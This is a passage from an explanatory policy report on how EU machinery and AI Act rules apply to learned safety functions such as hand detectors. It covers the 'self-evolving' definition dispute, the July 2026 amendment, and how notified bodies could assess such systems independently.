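The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and the industry disagrees about what it means. Developers normally freeze a model before sale, so its weights no longer change. If the phrase covers only models that keep learning in use, the notified-body requirement will apply to very few products.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models fall within these categories, because training is itself a kind of evolution and the resulting model is unpredictable in ways that conventional software is not. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it would benefit if more products needed one. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), published by the Austrian trade association Metalltechnische Industrie, cites recital 55 of the regulation to argue instead that fully trained AI falls outside them. The association's members would save the cost of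 an assessment under that reading.

The narrower reading fits the wording better. "Self-evolving" would be an odd description of a model that changes only with a new release. The regulation's safety requirements, as quoted by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, also oblige manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen model's behaviour doesn't evolve in that sense.

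The broader reading, which includes frozen models, fits the danger better. A frozen hand detector can miss an unfamiliar glove, and its maker has the same difficulty showing how often that happens. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, used frozen networks and still rejected many pictures of the construction worker. If the aim is independent review of safety functions that established methods can't assess, excluding frozen models would mostly defeat that aim.

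The European Commission's forthcoming guide to the regulation may settle the matter in practice. Experts approved its first chapters on 5 November 2026, but as of October the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide won't be legally binding, so a court could still reach a different conclusion. Until the guide is published, a cautious manufacturer can ask a notified body for an assessment anyway, which would cost much less than redesigning a machine already on sale.

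### How the AI Act now applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that perform safety functions in certain products. The requirements include risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Machine builders expected to have to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this in July 2026.

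The amendment moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B. Most of the act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

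*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The trade union federation industriAll Europe objects to the change, arguing that Section A guaranteed the strongest and most uniform protection. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an article in Social Europe, attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The machine builders' association VDMA supported the move in principle, but complained during the negotiations that new provisions were making it too complicated. It preferred the original rules to a halfway solution.

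From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety functions without detailed AI requirements. The critics are right that this is a gap, but moving machinery to Section B only partly explains it. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for all such products to August 2028, so machine builders would have had the extra time even under Section A. Because of the move, workers' protection now depends on how well the Commission writes the delegated acts. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, makes a similar point.

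The dispute about frozen models affects these requirements too. Under the AI Act, a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. The delegated acts will cover high-risk systems, so if a frozen model doesn't need a notified body, many of the new AI requirements probably won't apply to it.

### Can an outsider judge the argument?

Flexible rules are difficult for assessors to apply. An inspector can measure whether a guard is 500 millimetres from the dies, but must judge whether 172,800 pictures of stop signs are varied enough. DGUV Forum (2025), the magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a rigorous safety proof for AI as impossible with classical methods. An assessor trained only in those methods could check that every document was present and still overlook a serious weakness.

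The notified bodies acknowledge the problem in their guidance. A machinery body that assesses learned safety functions doesn't need full designation under the AI Act, but it must meet the act's requirements for independence and competence. The guidance predates the July 2026 amendment and may need revising. Formal qualifications are weak evidence of skill. Testing whether candidates can find planted flaws, as suggested earlier for safety cases, would be a better check.

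Countries that apply a vehicle regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could look for a less capable authority that asks few questions. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation 185 would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The United Kingdom's delegate replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. This avoids repeating the whole assessment in every country, but the other countries then depend on the first authority having done it well. Regulators have set up workshops to compare how they apply the rules, which should help.

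Even a skilled assessor needs the underlying data. SMIRK's average miss rate met its limit, and the problem with the construction worker was visible only in the separate figures for each person. A manufacturer that supplies only averages can hide such a problem without intending to or noticing it.

Assessors can also keep their own test data. By the rule of three, a notified body would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss to show that a hand detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 hands. It could film workers the developer had never seen, wearing gloves that the notified body chose. It would have to replace some of the films regularly, because developers who learn which ones their model failed can train the next version to pass them. Manufacturers who worry that assessors could leak trade secrets can let them inspect sensitive data on the company's premises.

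Independent checking is difficult even when a public authority makes the decision. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX but delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing made an automatic flight-control function considerably more powerful, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. That function pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Approval before sale gave little protection because the people with the information worked for the manufacturer.

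Notified bodies also have a financial conflict of interest, since a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

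The EU could try the same with notified bodies for learned safety functions, while there are still few of them. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, because a second assessor can repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about training data. But a second assessor could rerun the tests on a sample of certified hand detectors. A large difference in the results would be a good reason to check the first assessor's other certificates.
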